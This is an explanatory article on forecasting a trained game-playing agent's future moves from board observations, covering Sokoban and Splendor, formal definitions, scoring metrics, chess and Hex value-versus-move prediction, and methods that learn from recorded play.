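# Predicting the future actions of a trained game-playing agent from the board states it observes

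## Game agents, board observations and the forecasting problem

A game-playing agent is a program that receives a description of a game position and returns a move. Many are neural networks that learned by playing, and nobody wrote the rules they use to pick moves. Forecasting an agent's actions means predicting from the current game position what it will do some moves later, such as which way it will walk, which card it will buy, or whether it will reach a certain square within five steps.

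Predicting an agent's future actions is a young subject within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by collecting rewards. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, knew of no earlier work that formally compared how predictable different kinds of agent are. They were largely concerned with safety. For example, people could step in if they knew in advance that a self-driving car was about to run a red light. Damette, Szymanski and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Future Behavior*, wanted to help people who play a board game understand the program that plays alongside them. Both groups experimented on games, which suit this research because their rules are exact and a trained agent can generate as much play as researchers need to test a forecast.

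### Sokoban and Splendor

Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s. The player moves around a warehouse one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, push two at once or push one into a wall. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, and if the corner is not a target, the puzzle can no longer be solved, even though the player can keep moving. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that researchers commonly use, an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The game has no randomness or hidden information, so the same move from the same position always leads to the same next position. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and a careless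 push can make a level unsolvable long before the mistake becomes apparent.

Splendor is a competitive game for two to four players, who collect gems and spend them on cards. Space Cowboys' *Game Rules* (2024) provide for 90 development cards in three levels, with four cards of each level face up on the table, so that twelve are normally on offer. On each turn a player does exactly one of these things:

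- take three gems of different colours;
- take two gems of the same colour, if at least four of that colour remain;
- reserve a card for later and take a gold piece, which can stand in for any gem;
- buy a card, either from the table or from the player's own reserve, which holds at most three.

Each card a player buys permanently reduces the price of later purchases by one gem, and some cards also carry prestige points. Noble tiles give more points to players whose cards have the right colours. Once a player reaches 15 points, the players finish the round, and the highest score wins.

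Splendor's rule for replacing cards makes forecasting difficult. Whenever a card leaves the table, the top card of a face-down deck takes its place, and no player knows in advance which card that will be. A player may reserve a card straight from a deck without showing it to the others. Bravi, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2019), who built the research framework *Rinascimento* on Splendor, therefore class the game as partially observable. An opponent may also take the card the agent has been saving for. Damette and colleagues describe play as short cycles in which a player gathers gems for one or more turns and then buys a card. They call this purchase a "remarkable move" and try to forecast it.

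### States, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning treats play as a loop between an agent and an environment, which is everything outside the agent, including the board, the rules, the shuffled decks and the other players. At each step, the agent receives an *observation* of the environment's current *state* and returns an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a *reward*, a number that measures how good the immediate result was. An *episode* is one run of this loop from start to end, such as one game of Splendor or one Sokoban level.

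An agent's observation is the same as the game state only when nothing is hidden. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the simplifying assumption that nothing is hidden, which is true of Sokoban but not of Splendor. In both games, the agent receives a set of numbers that encodes the board, and this encoding is the board-state observation. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied receives an 8×8×7 grid, with seven numbers for each square. The Splendor agent of Damette and colleagues receives a list of 88 numbers, which covers most of what a human player could learn from the table.

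In the Sokoban reward scheme of *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), an agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, gains 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.01 for every step. Each attempt is limited to 120 steps. The sum of these rewards is the *return*. An agent that finishes a four-box level in 50 steps without dislodging a box has a return of 4 + 10 − 0.5 = 13.5. Researchers often discount later rewards so that they count for less. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86.

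The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) stresses that reward and value can conflict. In Sokoban, for example, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point immediately, but if that box now blocks the only corridor to the other three, the resulting state has very low value.

The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into probabilities over actions. It is written as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. In a Sokoban position, a policy might assign 70% to "up", 20% to "left" and 10% to "right". The agent can then sample from those probabilities or always take the most probable action, in which case the policy is called greedy.

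Training adjusts the network's weights so that the policy earns high returns. Actor-critic methods train the policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates value. Training makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the critic's estimate and less probable if it turns out worse. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is commonly used as an actor-critic method. PPO plays for a while with the current policy, then makes several passes of updates over that batch of play. It clips the training objective so that an update gains nothing by pushing an action's probability further than, say, 20% from its value before those updates. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero,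 which learns from games against itself. A tree search through possible continuations picks every move, and the network learns to reproduce the search's move probabilities and to predict the game's final result. AlphaZero also searches when it plays a match, so the network and the search together determine which move it makes from a position.

Forecasting begins after training ends, when the agent's weights and policy are fixed. Damette and colleagues note that fixing the policy is more a convenience than a necessity, but a forecaster that has learned an agent's behavior would need regular updates if the agent kept learning.

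A fixed policy can be stochastic. If the agent in the example above samples its moves, even a forecaster with a perfect copy of the policy will be wrong about the next move 30% of the time. Damette et al. and Chung et al. ran their agents greedily, which removes this source of error, so their accuracy figures apply to that easier case.

### Why the second move is harder than the first

Anyone with a copy of a fixed, greedy policy can find its next action without forecasting, by running it on the current observation and taking the most probable move. Predicting the move after that does require forecasting, because it depends on an observation that does not exist yet. Suppose a Splendor agent takes three gems now and looks certain to buy a particular card next turn. Before then, the opponent may buy a card and a new one will come up from the deck, so the policy will receive a different input,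 and that purchase may be impossible or unattractive even though the policy is the same.

The mathematics puts the gap in a precise place. *Reinforcement Learning* writes the probability of a whole course of play as a product of terms for the agent and terms for the environment. From that it follows that the probability of a particular series of L future actions, given the current state and action, is

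$$P(a_{t+1},\dots,a_{t+L}\mid s_t,a_t)=\sum_{s_{t+1},\dots,s_{t+L}}\;\prod_{k=1}^{L}p(s_{t+k}\mid s_{t+k-1},a_{t+k-1})\;\pi(a_{t+k}\mid s_{t+k})$$

Here p is the probability that the environment moves to a given next state, and the sum runs over every possible sequence of states. A forecaster with a copy of the agent can compute every π in this formula but lacks p. In Splendor, p depends on how the decks are shuffled and how the opponent plays.

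In Sokoban, every p is either 0 or 1. If the policy is also greedy, the sum reduces to a single path, and the first position determines all of the agent's later actions. Anyone with the agent and an exact copy of the game could find those actions by running the two together. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this but set the case aside because exact simulators are unavailable in most practical settings. That is a fair reason for road traffic, but Sokoban's rules are simple enough that an exact simulator is easy to write, so the difficulty in their experiments comes from the decision to withhold one. Their results are best read as evidence about situations in which the forecaster has to learn how the environment behaves.

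Memory complicates forecasting for some agents. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues examined is a recurrent network that carries activations from one step to the next, so earlier observations can influence its later moves. The agent may therefore move differently on two identical boards if it reached them by different routes. For such an agent, the state in the formula has to include the memory, and a forecaster that uses only the board is missing part of the policy's input.

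### The formal problem

Chung and colleagues state the task in general form. Write $H_t = (S_t, A_t, R_t)$ for the state, action and reward at step t, and $H_{t:T}$ for everything from step t to the end of the episode at step T. Given a fixed policy, the task is to estimate

$$P\big(f(H_{t:T}) \mid S_t, A_t\big)$$

where f is a function that picks out whatever the forecaster wants to know about the future. The current action $A_t$ stands among the givens, so the forecast proper starts one step later.

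Two choices of f matter most. In an action forecast, f returns the next L actions, and the task becomes estimating $P(A_{t+1}, \dots, A_{t+L} \mid S_t, A_t)$. The number L is the horizon. In an event forecast, the forecaster first defines an indicator g, which equals 1 whenever some named thing happens and 0 otherwise, and then estimates the probability that it happens at least once within L steps:

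$$P\Big(\bigcup_{k=1}^{L} \{g(S_{t+k},A_{t+k})=1\} \;\Big|\; S_t, A_t\Big)$$

The phrase "at least once" is there so that the prediction is a probability, which is what a person wants when asking whether a car will run a red light in the next minute. Reinforcement learning already had the generalized value function, which estimates how much of something lies ahead by adding up its discounted future occurrences. Chung and colleagues point out that this sum can exceed 1 when the event happens repeatedly, so it cannot serve as a probability.

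An event forecast can be right when an action forecast is wrong. For example, a Sokoban agent on open floor that is about to walk to the square diagonally up and to its left can go up and then left, or left and then up. A forecaster that picks the wrong order gets both actions wrong but is still right that the agent will stand on that square within two steps. The reverse can happen in Splendor, where a forecaster could predict the agent's next three actions correctly and still be wrong about which new cards will be on the table by then.

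The formula does not specify the target, the horizon or the scoring method, and a reported accuracy means little without them. A forecast of the next card a Splendor agent will buy can name either the card's position, with 15 possibilities (twelve on the table and three in reserve), or the card itself, with 90. The horizon can be a fixed number of steps or extend to the next occurrence of an event, such as a purchase.

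Forecasting methods differ most in what the forecaster has to work with. It may have only the current board and a record of past play. It may also have a copy of the agent that it can run on any position, the rules of the game in a form it can simulate, or the agent's inner state, meaning everything the agent computes while choosing its move. Of the two forecasters that Damette and colleagues built, one needs both the agent and a working model of the game, while the other needs neither but has to learn from many recorded games. The amount of recorded play also matters, and Chung and colleagues varied theirs from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

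### How to score a forecast

*Top-k accuracy* counts a forecast as correct if the true action is among the k actions the forecaster ranks as most probable, which makes it the most lenient of the usual measures. Damette and colleagues use it because Splendor players often work towards several cards at once, so a forecaster that ranks the eventual purchase second has still learned something.

Plain accuracy is a misleading measure for forecasts of whether an event will happen. If the event follows 100 of 1,000 positions, a forecaster that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time but useless. The *F1 score* instead combines precision, the share of predicted events that happen, with recall, the share of actual events that were predicted. If a forecaster predicts the event 120 times and is right 80 times, its precision is 67%, its recall is 80%, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the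 two, is 0.73. The forecaster that always predicts "no" has an F1 score of zero. When there are more than two possible answers, researchers can compute an F1 score for each and average them to get the macro F1. Bush and colleagues use macro F1 in Sokoban because the agent never steps on many of the squares again, so a forecaster could achieve high accuracy by always predicting "never".

*Exact-match accuracy*, the strictest measure of action forecasts, counts a forecast as right only if every action over the horizon is right. Five moves in four directions can form 1,024 different sequences, so random guessing would almost never succeed. Chung and colleagues report that a forecaster given one Sokoban agent's internal plan reached 87% on the agent's next five moves, compared with 40% when given only the board and the current action.

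A short calculation gives a feel for these figures. Suppose that the forecaster has the same chance q of being right about each action, and that its hits and misses are independent. Then the chance of getting five in a row is q⁵. If q⁵ = 0.87, q is about 0.97. If q⁵ = 0.40, q is about 0.83. The same q then gives the expected score at other horizons:

| Actions in the forecast | Forecaster with 87% over five | Forecaster with 40% over five |
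|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 83% |
| 5 | 87% | 40% |
| 10 | 76% | 16% |
| 20 | 57% | 3% |

A gap of 14 percentage points on a single action grows to 47 points over five. Over twenty actions, the better forecaster is still right more than half the time, while the other is almost never right.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because a forecast that has the agent heading for the wrong box will usually get several moves wrong. An exact-match score of 87% is compatible with any average accuracy per action between 87%, if every failed forecast is wrong in all five places, and 97.4%, if every failed forecast contains a single error. The estimate of about 97.3%, which assumes independence, is near the top of that range. For the score of 40%, the range is 40% to 88%.

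Chung and colleagues used a horizon of five steps in all their experiments, so the table's figures for ten and twenty actions are calculated rather than measured, and could be too low or too high. They may be too low because some positions, such as a narrow corridor with one sensible way out, are easier to predict than wide-open ones. In the extreme case, if 87% of positions were perfectly predictable and the rest impossible to predict, the score would stay at 87% over twenty actions instead of falling to 57%. The figures may be too high if later actions are harder to forecast than early ones, since each further step gives chance, or a mistaken idea of the board, more opportunity to make the forecast wrong.

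## Predicting the agent's moves, the best move and the winner are different tasks

From a single board state, a forecaster can try to predict what this agent will do, what the best move is, or how the game will end. These tasks are easy to confuse because strong agents usually choose good moves and good moves usually win. But a forecaster can do well at one and badly at the others, so high accuracy on one is weak evidence of skill at the rest.

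### What each prediction is about

The agent's move comes from its policy, π(a | s). To predict that move, a forecaster needs to know about this particular agent, including the mistakes it tends to make.

The best move depends on the game. In a two-player game such as chess, count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and let Q*(s, a) be the result if the agent plays a in state s and both sides play perfectly from then on. The best moves are the ones with the highest Q*:

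$$A^*(s)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Several moves can tie for best. Nobody can compute Q*, the value of each move under perfect play, for most chess positions, so researchers use a strong chess program's evaluations instead. "The best move" then means the move the program rates highest.

The expected result depends on everyone who will play the rest of the game. If the agent follows π and its opponent follows a policy ρ, the value of the position is

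$$V^{\pi,\rho}(s)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid s,\pi,\rho)\,z(\tau)$$

where τ is one possible continuation to the end of the game and z(τ) is its result. The sum averages over every way the game could go. Separating out the agent's next move gives

$$V^{\pi,\rho}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi,\rho}(s,a)$$

where Q with the superscripts π and ρ is the expected result if the agent plays a now and both players then follow their usual policies.

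The second formula is a weighted average, and different weights can produce the same average. Suppose a position offers three moves, which lead to a win 90%, 50% and 10% of the time and otherwise to a loss. One agent always plays the middle move. Another chooses the best or the worst move with equal probability. If the two agents play identically afterwards, both win half their games from this position, so a forecaster who knows only the value cannot distinguish them, even though they never make the same move in it.

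Changing the opponent has the reverse effect. The agent's policy and next move stay the same, but the value may change from a likely win to a likely loss.

### When the result is certain and the move is not

In a chess position where the agent has three moves that give immediate checkmate, all three are best moves. If the agent picks among them at random, a prediction that it wins will always be right, but a prediction of its move will be right only one time in three. If the agent is greedy, it will play the same one every time, but the position's value and the list of best moves are not enough to tell which.

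Suppose that, in a level position, the opponent has just taken the agent's queen with its own. Only one of the agent's pieces can recapture, and any other move leaves the agent a queen down. Every competent player would recapture, so the agent's move and the best move are both practically certain, but the result of the game is not. If such games end in wins, draws and losses equally often, the position's value is 0 and a forecaster predicting the result will be right a third of the time.

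*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes neural networks trained to judge chess moves without searching ahead. The networks sorted moves into bins by their chance of winning, and the training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance, however long it took. In a game against a human, the smallest network reached a position close to the first position above, where it could force mate in three moves with one knight check or in five with another. Both checks belonged in the top bin, and it played the slower one. Because the network had no memory of its earlier moves, it could also switch between winning plans, and it sometimes drew or even lost games it should have won. Those positions were certain wins under perfect play, but their value under the network's own policy was a little lower because each extra move was another chance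 to blunder.

Ties for best move also complicate scoring players by how often they find it. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of lecture slides about chess statistics, therefore counts both how often human players choose the move that a chess program lists first and how often they choose either that move or one of equal value.

### The case for predicting the result

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in two blog posts that a person can know how a game will end without knowing which moves will lead there. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is a poor chess player, so he would guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he could find, and his answer would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is still testable,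 because it makes him expect Kasparov to win. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive, and for that he needs to know only where his friend wants to go and that his friend can get there.

Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) describes a thought experiment about a chess game. On each turn, Yudkowsky assigns a probability to every move that Kasparov might make, and a computer picks a move at random using those probabilities. His forecast of the next move is exactly the same for this random player as for Kasparov, but he expects to beat the random player easily and to lose to Kasparov. An unlikely move from the random player is probably a blunder, while one from Kasparov is probably something brilliant that Yudkowsky missed.

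This shows that a person can know more about the result of a game than their move-by-move probabilities contain. Yudkowsky attributes this to limited computing power, since he cannot work out where every possible game would lead. His knowledge that Kasparov chooses moves to win partly makes up for this limit, and it applies to positions he has never seen.

The same reasoning appears to limit how well moves can be forecast. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. People who design a chess program better than any human must therefore give up predicting its exact moves, at least "without machine aid". *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the unpredictability of AI as an impossibility result.

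A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* argues that there is nothing mysterious about being able to predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it, and that this doesn't even require intelligence. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, but we can't predict when the heating will switch on without knowing the weather and how many people will be in the room. The temperature stays steady because the thermostat adjusts the heating to whatever happens. The same is true of a good Sokoban agent that can reach a solution by many routes.

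Yudkowsky's argument is convincing about mismatched players. It is much less useful when two players are equally good, as when AlphaZero plays a copy of itself, because there is no difference in skill from which to predict a winner. It also doesn't cover the individual actions that lead to the outcome. A passenger can know that the car will reach the airport without knowing whether it will run a red light, and a Splendor player can expect the agent to win without knowing which card it will buy next.

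### Predicting moves by assuming good play

In the philosophy paper *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) also assumes that the player is competent, but he uses this assumption to predict moves. He describes three stances a person can take towards a chess computer. From the physical stance, the person traces the effects of electricity through the circuits. From the design stance, the person follows the program's instructions and assumes that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, the person treats the computer as if it had beliefs and goals, works out the most rational move, and expects the computer to make it. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of his day had become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent's best hope of predicting them was to work out the best move.

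The intentional stance predicts the queen recapture exactly, but in the position with three checkmates it only narrows the choice to three. Dennett knew of this weakness and listed others. The person predicting may be wrong about the computer's information or goals, may not be good enough at chess to find the best move, or may be facing a program with a design flaw. He called such predictions "very precarious", though he thought they came true often enough to be useful.

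Design flaws are the most serious problem for anyone forecasting a trained agent's moves. A forecaster who assumes good play will be wrong whenever the agent blunders, and blunders may be what the forecaster most wants to predict. Dennett suggests a remedy when he discusses people who behave too irrationally for the intentional stance. He writes that an observer with enough evidence about how such a person responds can switch to a kind of design stance and predict from the pattern of responses.

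### A fixed policy can be copied, queried and recorded

A trained agent with fixed weights offers much more evidence than Kasparov does, because anyone with a copy can run it on any position. Arbital's argument sets aside this kind of machine aid. Whoever can predict Deep Blue's every move can play as well as Deep Blue, as Arbital argues, but a person with a working copy can do both without understanding the moves. Following a program's instructions by hand was hopeless in 1971 and still is, but a second computer can do it quickly. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained took 57 milliseconds on average to choose a move.

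Yudkowsky points out that predicting an opponent's exact moves would also require predicting the opponent's errors and limitations, which he describes as a problem of psychology rather than chess. If the agent is a greedy network with no memory, running a copy of it solves this problem, because the copy makes the same move whenever it receives the same input, even if that move is a blunder.

Researchers who test such agents have to work around this repetition. Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2017), in *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks*, tested players that always made the same move from the same position, so two of them starting from the usual Othello board would have repeated the same game. The researchers instead started games from 1,000 different openings and had the players swap sides, for 2,000 games per pairing. When Ruoss and colleagues put their networks on the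 chess site Lichess, they added a little randomness to the first five moves so that opponents could not win by repeating an earlier win. They still could not rule out that a persistent opponent would find weaknesses in a deterministic policy.

A program that searches until its time runs out may choose a different move on a slower computer, so an exact copy has to match the amount of searching as well as the code. To predict moves beyond the next one, a forecaster with a copy still has to predict the board positions the agent will face. An observer who has only a record of past games has to train a model that generalizes from the recorded positions to new ones, because nearly every chess game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before.

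### Learning to predict the winner in Hex

Models can also learn to predict the winner from the board. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, White the left edge to the right, and the game cannot end in a draw. In *Logic-based AI for Interpretable Board Game Winner Prediction with Tsetlin Machine*, Giri, Granmo and colleagues (2022) wanted to predict the winner with a model that people could interpret.

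A Tsetlin machine learns rules that list which pieces must be present and which must be absent. On a 6×6 Hex board there are 72 basic facts, one for each cell and colour. The researchers gave the machine 10,000 rules, half of which vote for a Black win and half against. Small counters determine which facts each rule includes. When a rule should match a training position, training moves its counters so that the rule resembles the position more closely. When a rule matches a position that it should not, training adds a condition that the position fails. The machine makes a prediction by counting the votes of the rules that match the board.

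The data were about 288,000 positions from games that a modified version of the Hex program MoHex 2.0 played against itself. Black won from 61% of them, so always predicting Black would be 61% accurate. The Tsetlin machine predicted the winner correctly in 92.1% of the test positions, compared with 90.7% for a neural network and 87.1% for a decision tree. Its accuracy was about the same early and late in the game. Giri and colleagues used 67% of the positions for training and 33% for testing, but do not say whether they kept positions from the same game in the same set. If they did not, some test positions may have closely resembled training positions, and accuracy on new games could be lower.

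One of the learned rules requires Black pieces on c4 and d2 and the absence of eleven specific pieces. The two Black pieces form a *bridge*, which means they do not touch but Black can connect them by filling either of two empty cells between them. If White takes one cell, Black can take the other. The bridge is therefore good evidence that Black will connect the pieces, but nobody can say which cell Black will fill until White takes one, after which Black's reply is easy to predict. A rule about the winner can be right without including the order of these moves.

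The rules also don't directly describe how MoHex chooses its moves, although they depend on MoHex's skill. The training labels record who won when MoHex played both sides. A beginner who failed to defend bridges would lose many of the positions that MoHex won, and a machine trained on the beginner's games would learn different rules. The labels don't record the result of perfect play either. The first player in Hex can always force a win from an empty board, yet White won some of MoHex's games. In the notation above, the Tsetlin machine estimates the value of a position when both players follow MoHex's policy. Giri and colleagues left predicting the winning move for future work. Even that would identify the move a player should make, which a given player might not choose.

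### Training chess networks on moves and on values

Ruoss and colleagues compared the three kinds of target directly. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. They then trained networks of the same design to predict one of three things:

- the *action-value*, which is Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a particular move;
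- the *state-value*, which is its estimate of the chance of winning from the position as a whole;
- the move that Stockfish rated highest, which the researchers call behavioral cloning.

Each network can play chess. The action-value network evaluates every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. The state-value network evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move that leaves the opponent in the worst position, so it needs the rules of the game to turn its predictions into a move. The cloning network plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability of being Stockfish's.

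The comparison used relatively small networks with 9 million parameters. The table gives ratings on the Elo scale, with the cloning network set at zero. A lead of about 260 points means scoring roughly 80% against the other player.

| Training target | Matched Stockfish's top move | Solved puzzles | Elo with the same number of games | Elo with the same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 63.0% | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
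| State-value | 58.5% | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's top move | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The action-value network had a large advantage when all three networks learned from the same games, because a position with 30 legal moves provides 30 action-values but only one state-value and one top move. A million games yielded about 1.6 billion action-values, compared with 55 million state-values and 55 million top moves. When every network trained on 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value networks were equally strong.

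The network trained to copy Stockfish's moves was the worst at matching them, even though it had almost as many examples as the state-value network. Ruoss and colleagues suspect this is because its training data include only the top move, not how good the alternatives were. They expect training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would largely close the gap, but did not test this.

In this experiment, a network that learned Stockfish's values also learned how the player chose, because Stockfish's move was by definition the one with the highest Stockfish value. This doesn't show that predicting values is generally the best way to predict moves. For a human, or for an agent with a systematic weakness, the same method would tend to predict the move Stockfish recommends, even when the player would choose another. The accuracy figures also understate how often the networks chose a best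 move, because when several moves tied, the researchers arbitrarily picked one as Stockfish's choice and counted the others as wrong.

Networks that match Stockfish's moves at similar rates can differ greatly in strength. The state-value network matched Stockfish only 1.8 percentage points more often than the cloning network, but its puzzle-solving rate was 11.8 percentage points higher and its Elo rating was 257 points higher. A harmless deviation and a losing blunder lower the match rate equally, but a single blunder can decide a game.

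Ruoss and colleagues also ran parts of AlphaZero as separate players. The part that suggests moves had an Elo rating of 1777 when it played alone. A player that chose moves using only AlphaZero's value estimates reached 1992, and the complete program, with 400 simulations of search per move, reached 2470. These players must often choose different moves, even though they use the same trained system, and in some chess positions a network's value output and its chosen move disagree. Anyone forecasting "AlphaZero's move" therefore has to specify which player they mean.

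### Predicting human moves and beating humans' imitators

In one Othello case, the better forecaster of a group of players is the weaker player. Liskowski and colleagues trained networks on games from French tournaments to predict which move a human would make. Among these networks, though, accuracy and strength rose together. Between 57% and 64% accuracy, each additional percentage point went with a rise of about 1.7 percentage points in the share of possible points won against 13 older programs.

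The relationship did not hold when Liskowski and colleagues compared their networks with Edax, a program that searches ahead. Looking five moves ahead, Edax chose the same move as the human about 60% of the time, while one of the best networks did so about 63% of the time on a slightly different set of positions. Yet Edax took about 90% of the points in games against that network. Increasing Edax's search from four moves to five did not improve its match with human moves, but raised its share of the points from 80% to 90%. The researchers conclude that Edax seems to play differently from humans, whom the networks had learned to imitate.

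A population is harder to predict than a single fixed agent. In their data, different people, or the same person on different days, sometimes made different moves from the same Othello position, so even a perfect forecaster that saw only the board could have matched at most 91% of the moves in the full set of games. This limit doesn't apply to the next move of a greedy agent without memory, because it always makes the same move from the same position.

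DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing itself, reports a similar split. The researchers also trained a network with the same design to imitate the moves of human experts. The imitator predicted professional players' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero predicted the results of their games better and beat the imitator within its first 24 hours of training. The researchers suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

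## Three ways to forecast an agent's moves

Researchers forecast a trained agent's moves by learning from records of its play, by simulating future play with a copy of it, or by reading its plans from its internal state. These methods need different resources and make different kinds of errors.

The differences are easier to see in an invented game where an agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, on a 4×4 grid. It cannot enter walls, and the game ends when it reaches a flag. Nothing happens by chance, there is no opponent, and the agent is greedy and has no memory.

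| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | | | | |
| **3** | wall | | flag | |
| **2** | | | | |
| **1** | agent | | | |

The agent is about to move up from a1 to a2, and the task is to forecast the three moves after that. The wall at a3 blocks the way up from a2, so any agent that plays well will go right to b2. From there it can reach the flag by going up and then right, or right and then up. The two routes are the same length, so a forecaster who assumes good play cannot tell which the agent will take.

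### Learning from records

A forecaster who has neither the agent nor the rules of the game can still watch the agent play and log every observation and action. The forecaster then pairs each logged position with the actions that followed and trains a classifier to predict those actions from the position. The forecaster tests the classifier on games held out from training, then applies it to new positions.

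This method directly estimates the probability of a series of actions, which is the left-hand side of the formula. It doesn't need to estimate the policy π or the environment's behaviour p separately, because the recorded actions already reflect both. For example, if an opponent in Splendor often takes the card that the agent wants, the log will record what the agent bought instead. This is the best reason to use records, especially when the environment is hard to simulate.

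Suppose the log for the grid game contains no game on this exact board. A crude classifier looks for positions with the agent on a2, the flag on c3 and a wall above the agent, and finds ten. In six of them the agent went right, up, right. In the other four it went right, right, up, because those boards had a second wall at b3. The classifier therefore gives "right, up, right" a probability of 60% and "right, right, up" a probability of 40%. The agent's route on any given board is fixed, so this uncertainty comes entirely from what the classifier hasn't learned. A better classifier with more games could learn that b3 matters.

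In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) tested this method without access to the agent's weights, training method or training environment. They recorded 500 episodes from trained agents in three games: Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the Atari games Space Invaders and Pong. Their network took the agent's current observation, along with its recent observations and actions, and predicted either its next action or its next ten.

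| Game | Accuracy on the next action | Accuracy on the next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

Zhao and colleagues do not say whether a ten-action forecast counted as correct only if all ten actions were right. That seems unlikely, because a forecaster that predicts 86% of single actions correctly, with independent errors, would get ten in a row right only 22% of the time. The ten-action column probably gives the average share of correct actions. The table also lacks a simple baseline, such as the score for always repeating the agent's last action, which could be high in games where agents hold the same direction for many frames.

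Five hundred episodes is a lot of play to collect from one agent. Rabinowitz, Perbet and Song (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, reduced the amount by training one network on many different agents in simple grid worlds. The network learned what agents tend to do in general, so it needed only a few observations to start predicting a new agent. Some of the agents moved at random, some followed fixed algorithms and some had learned by deep reinforcement learning.

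Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, worked from even shorter records. Their method shows a language model about 20 steps of an agent's behaviour and asks it to write many short Python programs that could have produced them. Each program λ then receives a weight according to how well it fits the record h of observations o and actions a:

$$P(\lambda\mid h)\propto P(\lambda)\prod_i P(a_i\mid o_i,\lambda)$$

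Each program outputs one action for each observation. To allow for noise, the method gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the rest. With six possible actions and an ε of, say, 0.1, each correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. If two programs start out equally probable, and one matches all 20 actions while the other misses three, the first ends up about 91,000 times as probable as the second. The method then runs the most probable programs on the current observation and combines their predictions by weight.

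| Whose behaviour | What the method predicted | Accuracy of the programs | Accuracy of asking a language model directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scripted agents on a grid | Next ten actions | 52% | 34% |
| People acting out the same ten routines | Next ten actions | 33% | 18% |
| Language-model agents in a household simulator | Next tool | 54% | 33% |

The scripted agents were short programs, with routines such as patrolling the edge of the grid, so they suited a method that looks for short programs. The inferred programs also did better than the other methods on the household agents, which were not short programs, although the task there was only to name which of 19 high-level tools the agent would use next. When Jha and colleagues moved a scripted agent to a different grid, the programs inferred on the old grid became less accurate but still did better than the other methods. The first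 forecast is slow because the method has to write the programs, but later forecasts take little computation because the computer only has to run them.

Predicting an unfamiliar agent is harder when its moves are partly conversation. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied language agents that bargained over how to divide a sum of money or negotiated the price of an item. They trained a forecaster on 13 agents, each built on a different leading language model, and tested it on 91 agents that students had built at a hackathon. The forecaster could not see the students' prompts or code. Given 0 to 16 of an agent's earlier games, it had to predict whether the agent would accept an offer, or what it would offer next.

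The researchers scored the accept-or-reject forecasts by AUC, the probability that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen accepted offer a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5. In bargaining, the best version scored 0.666 with no earlier games by the agent and 0.831 with 16. In negotiation, the best version scored 0.852 with 16. Some of this accuracy came from a small language model that read the public dialogue. The forecaster used that model's activations as extra data, but not its answer. This raised the bargaining score from 0.791 to 0.831 and cut the typical error on an offer in a $10,000 split from $552 to $473. The activations came from this separate model and not from the agent, so the forecaster still used only public information.

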